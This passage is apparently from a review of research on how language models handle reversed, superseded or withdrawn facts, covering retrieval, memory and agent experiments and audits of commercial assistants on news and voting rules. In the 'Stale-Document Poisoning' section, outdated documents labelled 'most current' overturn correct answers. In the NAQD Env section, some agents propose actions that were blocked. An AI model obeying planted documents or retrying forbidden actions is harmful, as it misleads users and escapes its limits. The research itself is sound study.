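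A record counted as a conflict when the model favoured the old name without the date and the new name with it. The conflict rate ranged from 4% of the remaining records for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B. In these cases, the models had learned the newer fact but still favoured the older one when the date was missing.

Putting a short date such as "In 2023:" before the question switched the models' preference to the new name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. Asking for the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. The comparison somewhat favors dates, because the researchers had selected these cases by how the models responded to a dated question. They also compared only two names at a time. When the models answered freely, they often produced definitions or other text, and no method reliably got them to give the new name.

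To use the worked example's terms, a model's memory resembles a pile of undated pages, many of them copies of each other. An older fact has had more time to be copied. Hossain and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the preference, but they did not test it directly.

### When an outdated document wins

A model that has learned the right answer can still answer wrongly after reading an outdated document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 317 changes: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They call these "knowledge reversals", but many are lasting replacements. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule that courts should defer to federal agencies on unclear laws. For each change, the researchers used dated official sources to write two very short documents,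 one supporting the current answer and one the old answer.

Their poisoning rate, P, covers only questions that a model answers correctly without a document:

P = (answers that become wrong after the model reads the outdated document) / (answers that were right without it)

Llama-3.1-70B, for example, answered 64 of the medical questions correctly on its own. After it read the outdated documents, it got 58 of those (91%) wrong.

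| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, a much stronger commercial model, answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, but it failed to answer 74 of those correctly after reading an outdated document.

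However, the rates in the table come from a harsh test. The prompt labelled each outdated document "most current" and instructed the model to follow it wherever it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. A careful person might well obey that instruction. A fairer prompt, which gave only the year and the recommendation, lowered the rate on medical questions from 75% to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even without the instruction, about a third of the correct answers changed to match the outdated document.

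When six models received the up-to-date medical documents instead, each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. The models could use documents well, but they gave outdated ones far too much weight.

A model can use the wrong version of a rule even when it has been given the right documents. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. These documents amend, replace and sometimes revert earlier ones, and each version remains correct for its own period. For instance, the government cut a baggage allowance for passengers to 36 kg in June 2025, but the correct answer to a question about 2018 is still the allowance from that year.

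In 116 of the questions, the prompt included the wrong version, stated confidently. Nine models also received the documents needed to answer correctly, yet the best of them, Kimi-K2.5, got only 27.6% right. The scoring was strict about dates, but partial credit would have added less than four points. The models apparently gave the false statement more weight than the official text beside it. This matters in ordinary use because people often paste old news reports into their questions.

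### What models do with dates

To find out whether models give a document less weight once something has replaced it, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 changes with a clearly documented end date for the old answer. They showed a model the same old document twice and altered only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. On one date the old answer was still correct, and on the other it was not. Their measure, the applicability gap, is:

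G = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it has expired)

A model that always switches at the right point scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. The researchers also ran versions of the test that included a sentence or a small table in the prompt showing when the document stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
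|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, even the large models hardly changed their answers. The researchers treat this as a failure to use temporal information, but that is only partly fair, because a document's age does not show whether anything has replaced it. If most medical advice lasts for decades, a model that has never learned of a particular change should keep the old answer. The test did not distinguish models that did not know about a change from models that knew and failed to apply that knowledge. The columns with an end date are easier to interpret. Once the large models had that date, they could compare dates almost perfectly. For a quick reversal, the end date usually has to come from a page about the reversal.

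Recognising an old document did not reliably help either. When asked to label documents as current, superseded or uncertain, one Llama model labelled every outdated medical document "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones. Models also sometimes judged a document superseded or uncertain and then followed it anyway.

The date on which a program collected a page deserves no weight, because it has no bearing on when somebody wrote the page. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this date by giving models two versions of a Wikipedia article, each with the true time of its last edit. In one example, the August 2024 version places the ice hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets, while the July 2025 version places him at the Boston Bruins. The models must name his team on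 16 July 2025, so the correct answer is the Bruins.

The researchers then attached collection dates of 16 and 17 July to the two versions, and swapped the dates. The swap should make no difference, because the text, edit times and question stay the same. But across 595 articles, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points when the older version, rather than the newer one, had the same date as the question. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%, and Phi-4 from 51% to 4%. On most of the questions they newly got wrong, the models gave the older answer.

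The effect also appeared on a separate set of 128 articles and when the collection dates were before the question date. Telling the models not to choose a version by its collection date barely helped, and they still lost 38 to 51 points. With invented companies and people, which the models could not have remembered, the losses exceeded 90 points.

Current commercial models did far better. On the same 128 articles, the swap changed the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by no more than 2.3 points. On the invented records, both scored 100% at their high reasoning setting. Fable 5.1 lost 14 points at the low setting, mostly because it added text or mentioned both answers. It gave the old answer alone in only one of 256 responses. Reasoning before answering cut the loss for the open model Qwen3.5-35B from 30 points to 11, but Nemotron-3-Nano, another open model that reasons, lost 52.

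The distance between dates mattered a great deal. When both collection dates fell months after the question date, swapping them changed accuracy by at most about six points. In a quick reversal, the announcement, the reversal, the collection of pages and the user's question all fall within a few days, and the weaker models did worst when dates were that close. Some web-crawling services supply collection dates, but Oh and colleagues did not measure how often those dates reach a model in practice.

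The customs questions show a more basic difficulty. A model needs the whole sequence of events to place a date in it. GPT-5.2 put events in the right order 66% of the time when the relevant documents were in the prompt, but only 31% of the time when it had just the passages that a search had found, because the search missed parts of the history. Accuracy fell much less on questions that depended on a single document. An assistant that finds the announcement but not the reversal has the same problem, and it can't fix this by reading dates more carefully.

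### A change and a change back

Most of these experiments test a single lasting change from A to B. A quick reversal often goes from A to B and back to A, in which case the right answer today is the original one.

South Korea was under martial law for six hours in December 2024. Two days later, a model whose training had ended that summer could correctly answer "no" to "Is South Korea under martial law?" without any information about the episode. The same model might also answer "no" if asked whether the president had declared martial law that week, which would be wrong. A test that asks only about the present state would miss this error.

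The table compares three simple rules, assuming that training ended before the first change.

| Rule | A, then B | A, then B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat what training taught | Wrong | Right about today, by luck |
| Believe any page newer than the training data | Right | Wrong if the page dates from the B period |
| Believe the newest page | Right | Right if the search finds the return and the dates are correct |

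The middle rule is the most worrying. In the poisoning test, the change is usually already in the model's training data, and the outdated document describes an earlier state. A developer could therefore improve the score by training the model to discount documents older than its training data. That training would not help with a news report from the night of the declaration in Seoul, which is newer than the training data but was out of date by the next day.

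The case selection also excludes many quick reversals. Hossain and colleagues required the earlier office-holder to have served for a minimum time, so that the name could become established in training data. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned within five days. The change from the last interim chief executive back to Altman would presumably be excluded, because the interim had served only a few days.

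Oh and colleagues used only two versions of each article, so their data can't show a change being reversed, which takes at least three. They also scored answers against dated reference answers without establishing whether each edit recorded a new event or corrected an old mistake. The distinction matters because a rule that picks the latest version available on the date in question would miss any later correction about that date. Sobhani and colleagues did include customs rules that the government reverted, but they didn't report a separate score for them.

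The worked example depends on how often an institution reverses itself and whether reports are independent or copies of one another. None of the four papers varies either factor in its questions. A model could therefore do well on all four sets of questions and still treat the four reports of 7 April 2025 as four separate confirmations.

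## Experiments in which a stated fact is withdrawn

In the experiments in the previous section, models chose between an old answer and a new one. A withdrawal is harder in one respect, because it removes evidence without replacing it. The model has to work out what the remaining evidence supports, and the right answer may well be the same as before.

Park and colleagues tested this with ten models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model first answered a question from a set of facts. The researchers then withdrew one or more of the facts and asked the question again, with the whole conversation, including the model's first answer, still visible to it.

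### A candidate loses priority

In the simplest of the four datasets, the rule is to pick whichever of three candidates has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority. The answer is still B, because B also has the highest score. If A had been given priority instead, withdrawing that statement would have changed the answer from A to B.

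Another dataset has short reports of people's movements, such as Mary going to the kitchen and then to the garden. Mary is still in the garden if the first report is withdrawn, but she is in the kitchen if the second is withdrawn. The other two datasets, FOLIO and ProofWriter, contain logic puzzles whose answers are "True", "False" or "Unknown".

The table gives average accuracy. "With reasoning" means that the model wrote a brief reason before its second answer.

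| Dataset | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Should stay, with reasoning | Answer should change | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Movements | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The candidate task gives the clearest result, because the models answered almost every question correctly before the withdrawal. On the logic puzzles, they often got the first answer wrong too, so some of the later errors are due only to weak logic.

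Scores varied widely around the average of 46.7%. OLMo-3-7B kept the right candidate in 0.2% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 97.8%. Size explains only part of this, since Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, scored 91.1% while the larger and newer Qwen3-14B scored 17.1%. Writing a reason first raised Qwen3-14B's score to 97.5%, but Mistral-7B's only from 5.4% to 9.0%.

The researchers also gave five of the models extra instructions after the withdrawal. One instruction was to answer from the remaining evidence and keep the previous answer if that evidence still supported it. Although this nearly gives the solution away, instructions of this kind raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four datasets in cases where the answer should stay the same. On the candidate task they added 8.6 points, but general advice to answer carefully added 7.0, so most of that gain may have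 come from the reminder to take care. Further training on such tasks helped much more.

### How the models lose the right answer

The models' written reasons show where some of them went wrong. In one case, U scored 701, X scored 774 and S scored 837, and S had priority. After the researchers withdrew the priority, two Gemma models correctly recalled that the highest score now decided the choice, but then wrote that X had the highest score, at 774. They had apparently ruled out S entirely, although the withdrawal removed only one reason for choosing it.

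The same habit can produce right answers by accident. In a paired version of the question, X scored 837 and S scored 774, so a model that just moved away from S could choose the correct candidate. The 93.1% result for answers that should change is therefore weak evidence that the models reconsidered anything.

Another error appears in the logic puzzles. One of them includes the facts that a bald eagle is blue and that it is big, and a rule that the eagle is blue if it is big. When the first fact is withdrawn, the eagle is still blue, because the second fact and the rule imply it. All five models whose written reasons the paper prints for this puzzle got it wrong. When the researchers withdrew the rule as well, the right answer became "Unknown". Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement "cannot be derived" and then answered "False". It treated a lack of support as evidence of the opposite, which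 confuses contraction with revision. The researchers picked this puzzle partly because so many models failed it, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

### From a withdrawn statement to a withdrawn order

Park and colleagues did not test news, so applying their results to news is an inference. "Withdrawn" can mean that a claim was retracted as false or that an order was rescinded after it was given. A model that treats a rescission as a retraction may take "the order was withdrawn" to mean that no order was given. It could then wrongly state that the US budget office never told agencies to pause grants in January 2025.

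A model could also disregard a real event because somebody withdrew a bad report about it. Reuters withdrew its story of a possible tariff pause on 7 April 2025, and President Trump ordered a pause two days later. An assistant that found both the withdrawal and the order might disregard the pause, although the signed order is sufficient evidence on its own. This would be another case of the candidate error, with the pause as S.

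News articles give a model more help than the experiment did, because a report that a government has withdrawn an order usually describes the order, often at length. The risk is probably greater with a headline or a one-line search excerpt.

### People and retracted information

People tend to keep using information after it has been withdrawn. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the readers also received another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

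Later reviews support the finding. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Misinformation and Its Correction* that retractions rarely remove the influence of false information completely. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a small influence remained on average. Retracted papers can also still influence researchers. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) note in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* that papers attract fewer citations after a retraction, but most of those citations are positive.

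Thelwall and colleagues tested whether a language model would do the same. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 well-known papers that had been retracted or corrected, or had raised other concerns, and asked it to judge each paper's quality 30 times. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and its average scores for 190 of the papers were relatively high. The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. It gave a positive answer about two-thirds of the time.

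This resembles the continued influence effect, but the cause may be different. The readers in the warehouse experiment had seen the correction, but GPT-4o-mini may never have encountered some of the retractions, because its training data ended in October 2023 and it had no search results. The first test also asked about quality without mentioning retraction. Thelwall qualified his conclusion too, telling Retraction Watch, in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, that the model did not seem designed to be aware of retractions "at the time that we tested it".

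In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, using the ten most-cited retracted papers in a public database and five recent retractions. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether a journal had retracted it and why.

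ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Claude did so for 7, and Gemini and ChatGPT 4 for 6 each. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. The scoring was strict, so calling a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong if the tool did not state that it was retracted. Still, SciSpace included retracted papers in its topic overviews without a warning in 8 of 15 cases. The results are more than a year old and come from free versions.

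*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that penalises an AI system for citing retracted work as support without a warning, but not for discussing the work's history neutrally. Similarly, an assistant should be able to mention a reversed decision as history, but should not rely on it without saying that it was reversed.

### Memories that later events overtake

A fact in an assistant's long-term memory can also become outdated without anyone explicitly withdrawing it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's advice about commuting.

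The researchers used a language model to write 400 scenarios of this kind, which human experts checked and edited. They buried the two relevant conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, these might be:

- whether the user still cycles to work
- a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, on the grounds that the user rides every day
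- a request for a commuting plan for the week

The table covers the easier half of the scenarios, in which both messages are about the same fact, such as the city where the user lives.

| Model | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Practical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that the old fact no longer held when asked directly, but it still went along with the fact most of the time when the user's question assumed it. Its score on questions with that assumption fell to 14% in the harder scenarios, where one change indirectly affects another fact. Its overall score of 55.2% was the highest of any standard model. These models date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

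Systems often answered wrongly even after finding the newer information. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system, running on GPT-4o-mini. On questions that assumed the old fact, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99% of those answers were still wrong.

News reports usually state a reversal explicitly, which should make it easier to recognise than a broken leg that rules out cycling. But users do ask questions that assume outdated facts. On 2 July 2026, for example, a user could easily have asked, "Since Fable 5 is suspended, which model should I use?" The STALE results suggest that a model might recommend a substitute even if it had just read that Fable 5 was back. This is again an inference from results about personal memories to news.

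Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds that a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, has crawled into a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a careful assistant might ask whether the user is on holiday.

None of the three questions tests whether the model still remembers the past correctly. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing such memories, notes that an outdated memory can remain valid as a historical record. The cyclist did cycle to work, and Fable 5 was suspended in June. A system that deletes the old memory could answer all three questions correctly and still say, wrongly, that the user never owned a bicycle.

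### Plans that have lost their basis

Some AI systems are agents, meaning they carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If someone withdraws a fact or a permission, an agent should stop only the actions that depended on it. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests this in a simulation.

Suppose action A needs evidence p, action B needs either p or q, and action C needs neither. If an authenticated message invalidates p, the agent should suspend A and carry on with B and C. If a later message restores p, as when a reversal is itself reversed, the agent may resume A, provided nothing else blocks it. For example, an agent that has lost both its evidence and its permission needs both back before it can resume.

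Abouzahra ran 350 scenarios with three models and three versions of the prompt, for a total of 3,150 runs. At each step, the model had to choose one of eight options, such as proceed, verify, withdraw or resume, for every action. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have. Only one run matched the correct policy throughout.

The models failed in different ways. In the largest set of scenarios, under one of the prompts, messages newly blocked 372 actions. Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none of them and often proposed the blocked actions again. Qwen2.5-3B withdrew 17 but also wrongly withdrew 21 others. Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 15 and wrongly withdrew only one other. It attempted fewer forbidden actions than the other two models, mostly because it more often declined or asked for verification. It also got less useful work done.

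The difference from the candidate experiment, where most models abandoned too much, may partly reflect how demanding the task is. Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested in both experiments, changed its answer correctly 96.8% of the time on the candidate task, so it can respond to a withdrawal when the question is short. In NAQD Env, it has to follow a long policy, track several dependencies and produce output in a fixed format, all within 384 tokens per step. Abouzahra acknowledges that any of these demands may have contributed to the errors. The three models are also small and date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

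### News that arrives after a decision

In *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026) studied agents whose decisions take effect later. In their main example, a user asks at 13:05 for somewhere to have dinner at 20:30, and the assistant picks a restaurant. At 18:40 the grid operator announces that the substation supplying the restaurant's district will go offline from 19:50. The choice was right when the assistant made it but is wrong by dinner time.

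Searching carefully at 13:05 could not have prevented this. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the chance that it still holds when the user acts is:

P(still holds) = e^(−λ(a + g))

Here a is the age of the evidence when the assistant decides, and g is the gap between the decision and the action. Even when the evidence is fresh (a = 0), the chance cannot exceed e^(−λg). For a fact that changes once every ten days on average, a three-day gap limits the chance to about 74%. The constant rate is a simplification, and Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real facts change in bursts. The risk of a quick reversal is probably highest soon after the announcement.

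Only later news can lift accuracy above this ceiling, and the model then has to read that news correctly. The researchers express the overall accuracy as:

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L]

In this formula, π is the share of decisions that should change, and K is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand. The symbol ρ is the chance that the decisive news reaches the model, S is the chance that the model then switches, and L is the chance that it switches without receiving that news.

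The test used invented places and companies so that models could not answer from memory. In one set of 128 decisions, half needed to change. Each model received all the news related to its choice and nothing else, which makes ρ equal to 1. Ministral 8B switched every time it should have, but it kept only 18.8% of the decisions that should have stood. Its accuracy was therefore 0.5 × 0.188 + 0.5 × 1, or 59.4%, barely better than the 50% it would have scored by ignoring the news.

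The next table shows how often models kept a decision that should have stood, with 16 decisions in each row.

| News related to the choice | Ministral 8B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disruption that ends before the activity | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A disruption that starts after the activity | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| Harmless news | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| A disruption to something the user does not need | 25% | 63% | 100% |

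The experiment in the first row most closely resembles a quick reversal. A problem arises but ends before it matters, yet Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned the original choice every time. They responded to the announcement without taking into account whether it still applied. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B abandoned 94% of the decisions for which the disruption would start only after the activity, even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore such changes.

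Claude Sonnet 4.6 made none of these mistakes. On another set of 75 decisions, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol was right every time, whether it received only the related news or everything published in the meantime, an average of 128 items per decision. The researchers did not run GPT-6.1 Sol on the set in the table. Their notices were short and reliable, and the stated times were enough to determine the answer. A news article that says only that a suspension began on "Friday" is harder for a model to interpret.

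## Audits of deployed assistants on current news

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a model the documents and asked what followed from them. Users of a finished product depend on the company's search system to find the documents first. Several groups audited such products on current news in 2025 and 2026. None set out to test reversals, but some of their questions come close to doing so.

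### Same-day questions from the BBC

The most detailed audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), covers news that was only hours old. Over 14 days, from 9 to 22 February 2026, it used the top 15 articles a day from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service from these articles, 2,100 in all. Six commercial models then answered every question with web search on.

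The questions covered details such as the host city of a round of peace talks or the number of detainees moved from Syria to Iraq. Each had five options, and the wrong ones included figures close to the correct one and statements credited to the wrong person. Every prompt included the day's date, which removed one common source of error.

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini (69.0%). In 2022, the best systems scored about 60% on a similar test of weekly news questions.

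These scores overstate the models' accuracy because the listed options always include the right answer. On 6 April the researchers asked the models one day's questions both with and without options. Without them, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 22, although the ranking stayed the same. People don't normally give an assistant five possible answers, so the lower figure is probably closer to accuracy in everyday use.

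Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the right topic but with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. A model asked about it found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Errors like this helped make Hindi the weakest language for every model, with an average of 79.3% against 89% to 91% for the other languages. The researchers sent all their queries from the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to turn up.

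An assistant that finds the announcement of a decision but misses the reversal would make the same kind of mistake. The classifiers attributed only 27 errors to confusion about time and 23 to a dropped qualifier, such as "proposed" for a measure not yet enacted. Suzgun and colleagues think 27 is too low, because the classifiers counted some date errors as cases of a wrong source. All three classifiers agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the categories are also fairly rough.

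With search switched off, accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still answered 51% to 61% correctly, far above the 20% expected from random guessing. They could evidently infer much of the day's news from what they already knew about a subject. Background knowledge predicts sudden reversals badly, so these questions may make answering without search look safer than it would be after a reversal.

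### Questions with a false premise

For four days the researchers also rewrote the US and Canada questions so that each contained one subtle falsehood. They added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and asked each of four models 100 of these questions.

In one case, the BBC had reported, citing the Center for Progressive Reform, that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation", and 53% was among the options. Another question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, and one option repeated the article's description of the nine people who died. In both cases, a model could find the right article and still choose the wrong answer.

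The four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. The table shows how often each model answered an altered question correctly and how often its written reasoning pointed out or corrected the falsehood.

| Model | Correct answers | Falsehoods noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

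Claude noticed 78 falsehoods but gave only 46 correct answers, so on at least 32 questions it noticed the falsehood and still chose the wrong option. Grok must have answered at least 11 questions correctly without noticing anything wrong. Suzgun and colleagues explain this by treating detection and recovery as partly separate skills. To detect a false premise, a model has to compare the question with its sources. To recover, it has to find the true facts and choose an answer that fits them. Claude often failed to recover, while Grok's searches often turned up the right facts even when it had not recognised the false premise.

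The test format may exaggerate the gap. The researchers describe a correct response as one that rejects the premise or recovers the true facts, but elsewhere they equate accuracy with abstaining. In the two examples above, "insufficient information" seems to be the only correct option. A model that selected 53% but explained that the figure came from a different organisation would get no credit, even though a user who read the explanation would learn the truth. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, warns that open-ended questions would probably expose other kinds of failure. With four models and 100 questions each, the ranking is only suggestive.

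Assistants did much better on false claims that journalists had already debunked. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, tested six models with leading questions about disputed election claims. The models refuted the claim in 91% of 300 English answers. They did worse on vaguer subjects, and five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot collection in North Carolina. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots also did "surprisingly well" on these, according to the headline.

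The difference makes sense if models rely on finding a page that contradicts the claim. Fact-checkers had written many such pages about election fraud, but nobody had written one about a falsehood that Suzgun and colleagues had just made up. A question that assumes an outdated fact, such as that Fable 5 is still suspended, may be harder than either kind of falsehood, because its premise used to be true and a search will find genuine reports that support it. None of these audits measured that case separately.

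### Election rules that had changed

The ISD audit also included ordinary voters' questions, and it is the closest of these studies to a test of reversed decisions. The researchers chose ten US states partly because their election rules had recently changed or faced lawsuits. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 voter questions per state in English and Spanish, which gave 1,800 answers. They had already prepared full answers from official sources, including any pending changes, and they recorded outdated answers separately from other errors.

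In English, 6% of the answers were outdated, another 6% were wrong in some other way, and 16% left out something a voter would need. GPT-5.5 gave a complete and correct answer 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on outdated information most often, in 20% of its English answers. In Spanish, 18% of the answers were outdated or wrong, compared with 12% in English.

One of the models' worst results was on a question about Pennsylvania mail ballots. Until 2025, election officials could reject a ballot if the voter had left the date off the outer envelope or written the wrong one. A court then ruled that such a mistake could not disqualify an otherwise valid ballot, but every model still gave the old rule in at least one of the two languages.

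When Arizona officials cannot match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. The older law allowed five business days in elections that included a federal office, but a temporary law covering the 2024 to 2026 elections made it five calendar days. De la Fuente and colleagues found that every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. A voter who relied on that answer could confirm the signature too late. If the temporary law lapses as planned, the same answer will become correct again even if the models have not improved.

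No model scored above 70% on the Arizona questions, and the scores were close together. The researchers suspect that up-to-date pages were hard to find, since a weakness in particular models would have spread the scores out more. On the Ohio questions, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests differences between the models.

Models also left out exceptions that they evidently had access to. Utah asks voters for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials could still accept a ballot without one by checking the signature. The models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers to direct questions about this rule. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the number nine times and the signature check only four. Similarly, Chao and colleagues found that models often recognised a change when asked about it directly but overlooked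 it in a practical request.

A later study found a similar share of errors. In October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Mode and AI Overviews for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

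Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each product received the same number of questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. Bot Mutiny doesn't report the number of questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had done part of the work through the developer API. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to questions about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". This objection seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, and it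 doesn't address the finding about voting rules.

### Fifteen assistants and 44 changed facts

Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* comes from the search-marketing trade, which advises companies on how they appear in search results and, increasingly, in AI answers. In early July 2026, its author put 50 questions in German and English to 15 assistants in their default consumer settings. The correct answers to 44 questions had recently changed, and those to the other six had not. The author also scored the responses and describes the counts as "directional, not lab-grade".

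The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers to the questions about changed facts. The article reports this as 16% of 1,500 answers, but that total includes answers to six questions about facts that had not changed. Fifteen assistants answering questions about 44 changed facts in two languages gave 1,320 relevant answers, so the error rate was 18%. The number of errors varied widely by assistant, with none from Claude, three each from Meta AI and DeepSeek, eight from ChatGPT, 20 from Google AI Mode and 52 from Copilot.

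Outdated answers often came with a current date, so the date doesn't show that the information is up to date. Qwen named the iPhone 16 as Apple's current series "as of July 2026", although the iPhone 17 had been on sale since September 2025. Mistral gave €49 as the 2026 price of Germany's national public transport pass, which had risen to €58 in 2025 and €63 in 2026.

One question concerned Germany's reduced 7% tax rate on restaurant meals, which expired at the end of 2023. The government reintroduced it on 1 January 2026, so the answer that was correct in 2023 was correct again. Google AI Mode answered that the reduced rate had expired, which was true in 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT gave the current 7% rate in German and the old 19% rate in English.

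The assistants made no errors in 195 answers, including some repeats, about the six facts that had not changed. One of these facts was Germany's monthly broadcasting fee, which an official commission had recommended raising from €18.36 to €18.94. The proposal had been widely covered but had not been enacted, and all 15 assistants gave the correct fee of €18.36. This is encouraging, because they could easily have mistaken the proposal for a real increase.

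The 195 answers about unchanged facts cover only six facts, which is too few to support the article's broader conclusion that assistants miss changes but don't invent them. Even if 39% of all unchanged facts were ones that at least one assistant would get wrong, a random sample of six would include none of them about 5% of the time. Also, not all of the 242 errors were outdated facts. For Germany's basic tax allowance, Perplexity gave €12,816, which was neither the 2025 amount nor the 2026 one. The author counted this as a missed change, but it looks more like an invented number.

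### The same question before and after

An audit has to ask a question more than once to show whether an assistant later corrects itself. From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim the charity was checking. The reporters asked shortly before publishing their article on the claim and again once it was online.

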